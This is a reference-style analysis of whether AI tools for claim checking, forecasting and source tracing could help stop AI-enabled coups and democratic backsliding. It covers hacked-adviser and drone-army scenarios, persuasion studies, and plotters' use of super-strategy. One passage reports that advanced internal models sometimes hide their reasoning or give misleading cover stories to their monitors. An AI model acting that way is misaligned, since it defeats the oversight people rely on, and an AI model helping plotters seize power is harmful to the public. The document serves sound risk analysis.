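Hadshar concedes that a very powerful executive could present the public with an unpopular takeover that can no longer be reversed, or could collude with powerful private actors against the public. She responds to the first possibility by asking why people had failed to see the takeover coming and coordinate against it. One possible answer is in her 80,000 Hours profile, *Extreme power concentration*, where she warns that very fast AI progress might erode people's ability to understand what is happening and act in their own interests. If so, people could understand events least when the danger is greatest.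 Her reply works best if the tools are in wide use before progress speeds up.

### Tools for a few influential people

Hadshar thinks better understanding could help even if only some people have it. She accepts that many of the benefits of provenance tracing and reliability tracking depend on people using and trusting them widely. But automated open-source investigation could help journalists even if nobody else had it, and lawyers or economists with better tools could give more effective advice. A reflective assistant could matter a great deal if it changed the decisions of a handful of officials.

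Past cases make this plausible. Riedl and colleagues list investigative reporting and independent court decisions among the main ways people have resisted democratic backsliding. In Brazil, Jair Bolsonaro never gained control of judicial appointments or the electoral authorities, and the courts held him back. In such a country, a few hundred well-equipped judges and reporters could have a disproportionate influence.

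They are also the people a would-be autocrat targets. A captured legislature can pack the courts and let friendly businessmen buy the newspapers, and a newspaper under new ownership may not publish what its software finds. Where elites collude, the influential users may themselves share the gains. Hadshar notes a related dual-use worry about giving forecasting and scenario planning only to elites.

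Singh's theory suggests a further limit that she doesn't discuss in her note. During a coup, officers need to know the same thing at the same time. A general with an excellent private adviser might learn that a coup has little support, but would still have to guess whether the other generals knew it. Narrow adoption therefore works better against a corrupt contract or an unlawful decree, because one good investigation can become public and inform everyone else.

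### Building without legislation

A small team can start building a claim checker right away, whereas many other defences need a law or an AI company's consent. Hadshar therefore considers epistemic work unusually tractable, though she grants that getting people to adopt the tools is hard. She also argues that the tools' success is roughly uncorrelated with the success of defences that depend on government or company policy, so adding them makes the defences as a whole more robust.

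An invented example shows how much depends on the failures being uncorrelated. Suppose a set of AI laws and a set of epistemic tools each have a 50% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, both fail 25% of the time. Now suppose an event that disables both has a 20% chance of happening, and that each otherwise fails independently often enough to keep its overall chance of failure at 50%. Both then fail about 31% of the time. The tools still help a good deal, since the laws alone would fail 50% of the time, but they help less than Hadshar's assumption implies.

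A government that takes over frontier AI development could weaken the rules for AI and also cut outsiders off from the models their tools run on. A government that censors the press could also ban claim checkers. The tools also depend on other institutions, because a journalist's discovery stops a power grab only if a court, a legislature or an electorate can still act on it. Hadshar's claim is most likely to hold for tools that many organisations run independently, on models from several developers.

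### Three scenarios from the coups paper

Hadshar doesn't apply her argument to particular plots. The following analysis of where a tool could interrupt three scenarios from the coups paper is original to this reference.

In the executive coup, the head of state begins by moving all frontier AI development into a new agency on grounds of national security. This is the best time to intervene, because legislators can still refuse or attach conditions, and they could use scenario planning to see what a president might do with sole access to the best AI. Once he has that access, his opponents' claim checkers have to compete with his better systems. Journalists could still use AI to compare thousands of prosecutions and show that he targets opponents. When he blames a foreign power for his own cyberattack, provenance tracing might delay a vote on emergency powers, as with the minister's claim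 about the electricity grid. Proving that he ordered the attack, though, would probably require secret records or a whistleblower. By the time he dissolves the legislature, people can use these tools to learn what has happened, but not to restore the checks he has removed.

The military coup leaves much less time to respond, because the hacked AI adviser gives every officer the same false message at once, as the radio station does in Singh's theory. Months earlier, a risk assessment could have shown the defence ministry the danger of letting most officers depend on one system. During the coup, officers would need a second channel that the hackers didn't control, that showed who had really joined, and that every officer knew the others were watching. An army would have to install this channel and rehearse using it in advance, and a claim checker on an officer's phone would be a poor substitute.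 Forecasting could even do harm. If enough officers already believed the false message, an accurate forecast would be that the coup was likely to succeed, which would give the remaining officers a reason to join.

In the drone scenario, an AI company replaces its own employees with AI, earns trillions of dollars and builds a vast base of factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company, its chief executive orders the robots to manufacture an army of tiny drones, which neutralise key military and government officials. During the build-up, investigators using AI might notice the company's purchases, power use and construction, and a forecaster could estimate how quickly its factories could switch to weapons. But the factories have legitimate uses, so these findings would help only if they persuaded the government to follow the recommendation in Forethought's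 coups paper and oversee any factory that could rapidly and discreetly switch to making autonomous weapons. The government already saw the company's power as a problem, and its attempt to act on that set off the coup. Once drone production has begun, only a rapid warning to people who can physically stop it would help, and the factories may have no human workers to give one.

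## Forethought's caveats and how far they weaken the case

In each of these scenarios, someone must have good tools and trust them before the plot is far along. Forethought's writers give several reasons why that may not happen, and why the tools could sometimes help the plotters instead.

### Power grabs that come before good advice

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the problem of timing in reply to sceptics who think most preparation can wait. The sceptics argue that a misaligned superintelligence would take over regardless, while an aligned one could solve humanity's other problems on request. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some kinds of work can wait. For example, there is little point in searching by hand for new drugs if AI will soon do it far better.

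MacAskill and Moorhouse think power grabs are different because a small group could take complete control of a country or an AI company with AI well short of superintelligence. Nobody could then use a later, wiser system to restore the balance of power, because the winners would control it. They expect this danger to come earlier than a takeover by AI systems themselves, since AI can seize power more easily with help from people who already have some. They also think AI may disrupt how a society reasons before anyone can use AI to manage the disruption.

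Their answer is to start early. Good data, well-chosen questions and software built around existing models could bring a useful adviser forward by a few months, which might be enough for it to arrive before the danger does. Officials also have to be able to use it. Procurement and privacy rules may keep the best models out of government offices at a critical moment, and an official who has never used an AI adviser may not trust one in a crisis. Gradual progress makes it hard to see that the moment has come, so MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a signal in advance, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, writing for Forethought, add that a single team can often speed up a helpful tool, whereas delaying a dangerous one may require wide agreement.

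The timing problem is most serious for tools that need extremely capable AI, such as an adviser that could detect a superhuman strategist's deceptions. It is less serious for forecasting, where AI systems have already caught up with professionals, and for source tracing, which is mostly clerical work. But the advantage of an early start lasts only if users keep getting access to better models, because an adviser running on a 2026 model would do poorly against a plotter using a 2028 model.

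### Stronger models inside AI companies

People trying to check a power grab may not have access to the best AI tools. In April 2026 Forethought published *The good, the bad and the ugly*, an article on how AI could improve or damage people's ability to work out what is true. It predicts that access to the best systems and to computing power will be unequal, and argues that this favours abuse. In one of its scenarios, companies and countries with a lot of computing power easily distract the public from inconvenient facts and outmanoeuvre anyone who tries to hold them to account. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* describes a related risk, "epistemic power concentration", in which whoever has the best tools uses better information to gain money or political influence, and so stays ahead.

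A gap between public and private models already exists. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August that its staff were heavily using an unreleased model for coding and other work, and that it had no plans to release it. The company described the model as one of many exploratory versions it routinely trains. Three months later, Mills (2026), citing more than two dozen sources, reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. According to Mills, insiders were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and an Anthropic mathematician had already used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years.

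These reports contain no evidence that anyone is using the models to seek power. The companies have struggled to make them safe enough to release, which is a good reason to hold them back. But holding them back has the side effect of creating exclusive access, one of the three risk factors in the coups paper. A journalist investigating either company would have to use weaker AI than its executives have.

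Lukas Finnveden, a co-author of the coups paper, had proposed a remedy in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). He thinks that if AI becomes powerful enough at forecasting and analysis, it could be essential for AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get access at around the same time, so that each can check the others. This doesn't work for a model that is too dangerous to share. For such a model, the coups paper's fallback of letting outsiders monitor how insiders use the system is more suitable, but it depends on the company's cooperation or on a law.

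How much the gap matters depends on the task. People don't need the best model in the world to discover that eight headlines rest on one ministry briefing, but they may well need it to plan against a rival who has a better planner.

### The same tools in the hands of plotters

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "super-strategy" for AI that gives its user better strategic advice than any team of human experts could. It might play opponents off against one another, find loopholes in the rules, search vast amounts of data for blackmail material and test thousands of plans against models of how rivals would react. Forethought's scenario-planning tool would do much of this for a government department.

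Coordination tools have the same problem. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that some could help small cliques gain power and keep it at everyone else's expense. Forethought's article on such tools lists plotting a coup among the possible misuses, particularly of confidential tools. In the earlier example of an army with ten commanders, where a coup needs six, a colonel who wants to recruit them risks arrest each time he approaches one. A trusted AI mediator could remove most of that risk by asking each commander in private and revealing the answers only if six said yes. But loyal commanders could use the same mediator to find out that seven of them would resist, so the technology doesn't obviously favour either side.

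Forethought proposes building the versions of these tools that favour defence. It expects the benefits to outweigh the harms for some designs, partly because better coordination would help the rest of society organise against abuses, but it isn't yet confident which designs those are. For example, its tool for introducing people with shared aims can help a state carry out surveillance if many people can see what users want, or help criminals collude if nobody can.

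Source tracing looks more promising. In *The good, the bad and the ugly*, Forethought suggests it may inherently favour defence, because it is hard to fake where a claim came from. Politicians might adapt by using subtler language, but readers would still be better off. A plotter gains little from learning the true origin of his own false story, but he might gain from tracing a leak to the official responsible. Even this tool therefore needs some protection for confidential sources.

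A more general argument is that defenders have the easier job, because it is often easier to check whether a plan has some property than to devise a plan that has it, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving one. An opposition party's AI might therefore find the clause in a 900-page bill that lets the president dismiss judges, even if a better AI drafted the bill. But this assumes that the party can see the bill and knows what to look for. A drafter could split the change across five harmless-looking bills so that no single clause reveals it, and the hard part would then be deciding what to check. The argument offers some reassurance about backsliding through legislation, but very little about a coup planned in secret.

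### Persuasion at scale

MacAskill and Moorhouse use "super-persuasion" to mean AI that can argue for any claim, true or false, as skilfully as an army of top lawyers, lobbyists and marketers. They estimate that the world spends around ten billion dollars a year on propaganda and hundreds of billions on digital advertising, so there is plenty of money to develop it. People without strong defences might come to believe more falsehoods.

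Some of this ability already exists. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or human persuader, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included four world champion debaters, who chose the topics, were paid to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

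| Persuader | Shift in agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI's advantage came largely from how much it said. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and only tied with the coached debaters.

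When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. If a 1.9-point shift carried over to votes, it could decide a close election, but it wouldn't produce the landslides in the coups paper's backsliding scenario. The participants had also agreed to take part in a paid study, and a campaign would find it much harder to get millions of voters to discuss policy with a chatbot for 15 minutes. But a single conversation is weak evidence about the influence of an AI companion that someone talks to every day for years, which is one of the cases that worries Forethought.

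In the same scenario, the head of state wins with finely tuned messages, but evidence on AI persuasion counts against this. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. Training with ten times more computing power added about 1.6 points, while extra training for persuasion made a small model that anyone can download as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o, then a leading model. In persuasion, at least, a large lead in computing power seems to give only a modest advantage, and an opposition party could afford a persuasive AI of its own.

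Hadshar's argument would be stronger if true claims were more persuasive than false ones. Finnveden calls this "asymmetric persuasion" and in 2024 cited a test in which models were noticeably better at convincing people of true things. But in the 2026 study, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion, and people were hardly more likely to suspect a persuader of making things up when more of its claims were false. Lying doesn't seem to help either, since telling a model to fabricate evidence in the 2025 study didn't make it more persuasive. If truth has no advantage in these conversations, something else has to penalise falsehood, which strengthens the case for software that checks claims as they arrive, because readers evidently can't do it themselves.

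Changing minds may not be enough, however, because Hadshar's argument depends on informed citizens voting, protesting or putting pressure on a court. In two further experiments with 14,779 British adults, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that a short conversation with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. Giving people information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures, though it still increased them. The increase in signing was also concentrated among people who already agreed. A good briefing might therefore convince people that an emergency decree is dangerous without getting them to act, while a leader uses AI to mobilise his existing supporters. Signing a petition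 takes very little effort, so this is only weak evidence about protests.

### People who stop listening

MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry about the opposite reaction. Once people know that AI can argue well for anything, they may become stubborn and sceptical of every argument, including good ones. People who know that fake videos exist can already dismiss any inconvenient footage from a source they don't trust. A newspaper that used AI to show that a president was prosecuting his opponents selectively might persuade nobody, even if its analysis was correct.

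A leader could encourage this deliberately. A reader commenting beneath *The good, the bad and the ugly* points out that convincing fakes can work without fooling anyone, by making people correctly recognise that the truth is hard to establish, so that they give up and fall back on loyalty to their own side. This would suit a leader who is removing checks step by step, since he mainly needs his opponents to stay unsure and do nothing.

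There is little sign of such stubbornness so far. According to the 2026 persuasion study, labelling a message as AI-generated hasn't been found to make it less persuasive. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that AI systems can earn trust by correctly answering questions that people can check, and that this trust will extend to more controversial questions. It might, but the losing side in a dispute over a court reform would have an obvious reason to reject the system's verdict, however good its record on other questions.

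### Tools that don't deserve trust

Scepticism is sometimes the right response. In the 2025 persuasion experiments, an AI model with web search checked the persuaders' claims, and its ratings largely matched those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate overall, but in one experiment it rated more than 30% of the claims made by GPT-4.5, one of the most advanced models tested, as inaccurate. Instructions to use plenty of facts made the problem worse, cutting the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% in one version of GPT-4o. These models were trying to win an argument rather than answer a question, and they are now more than a year old. In the 2026 experiments, some newer models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate, so the choice of model matters a good deal.

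Flattery is harder to measure. Forethought says that getting an AI representative to serve its user's real interests, rather than just please them, is an unsolved problem. Mills reports that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a misleading "cover story" to the people monitoring them. An AI adviser's explanation of its own advice is therefore weak evidence that the advice is sound. Links to public documents are better evidence because a reader can follow them.

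In *AI for AI for Epistemics*, Forethought calls the general danger "epistemic misalignment", in which a powerful tool steers people away from the truth in ways they can't detect. The risk depends on whether anyone can find out the right answer. Forecasts are fairly safe, since events show which were right. The risk is greatest in areas such as philosophy, where developers who train a system on answers that people find helpful may end up with one that is merely convincing. The risk in judging whether a reform threatens democracy lies somewhere in between.

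Finnveden suggests several ways to make trust more justified. Independent evaluators could check whether an AI tells different audiences contradictory things. Testers could make a forecaster as subtly misleading as possible and see whether its users notice. Groups with different political loyalties could each verify the same system, or train their own truth-seeking AI and see whether the results agree. Agreement between rival groups would be reassuring, but less so if they all started from the same model, because each AI could inherit the same bias or secret loyalty.

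AI decision tools don't help with a leader who doesn't want good advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that officials could already listen to impartial experts, yet often choose advisers for loyalty, personal connections and political views. Officials may choose AI advisers the same way. Decision tools for the top of government therefore seem more likely to prevent honest mistakes, such as buying robot soldiers without deciding whom they should obey, than to restrain a president who wants more power.

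### Early advantages and the problem of adoption

Forethought's main reason for urgency is that good and bad reasoning both tend to reinforce themselves. People with reliable information find it easier to recognise better sources, while people with poor information may reject the sources that could correct them. *The good, the bad and the ugly* gives the example of Scientology, which treats psychiatry's rejection of its claims as evidence of a conspiracy. AI adds new ways for this to happen. Developers train new models partly on text from older models, so errors can carry over, and how early systems behave shapes what users expect and will pay for.

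Two things have limited such spirals in the past. Distorting what a whole country believes took many willing helpers, who became harder to find as the distortion grew more obvious. AI could do their work, just as it could replace the soldiers who might refuse to join a coup. People also learn to see through new kinds of deception, but the deception may improve much faster than they learn. Forethought still expects some limits, since people aren't infinitely suggestible and can often check claims against the outside world. Its historical examples show that good and bad habits can last a long time, but not how likely either extreme is. Forethought thinks either is possible.

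If early conditions do compound, it matters what holds the tools back. According to *AI for AI for Epistemics*, the main obstacle two years before it appeared was the quality of the underlying models, but many useful tools are now possible and just need someone to build them. The paper expects that as AI takes over more of the research and programming, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build strong tools quickly, and the hard part will be knowing which ones deserve trust and getting people to trust them. This weakens one of Hadshar's premises over time. A small team can start work on a claim checker without anyone's permission, but so can a propagandist. Today, building a good one also requires careful editing and knowledge of the subject, which responsible organisations are more likely to have, but automation would reduce that advantage.

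Forethought is particularly concerned about "trust lock-in", where a mediocre or slanted tool becomes popular first and keeps its position by recommending itself. It wants open systems that outsiders can audit, and suggests that well-meaning organisations with little money focus on evaluating other people's tools. It doesn't think fear of lock-in is a reason to wait, since some tool will become established first anyway.

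Another reason to move early, according to Finnveden, is that people are more willing to support a powerful new method of finding the truth while they still expect it to confirm their views. Two rival parties might both back a shared claim checker today, each confident that it will mostly show the other to be wrong. After it has shown one of them to be wrong a few times, that party will be much less interested in funding it.
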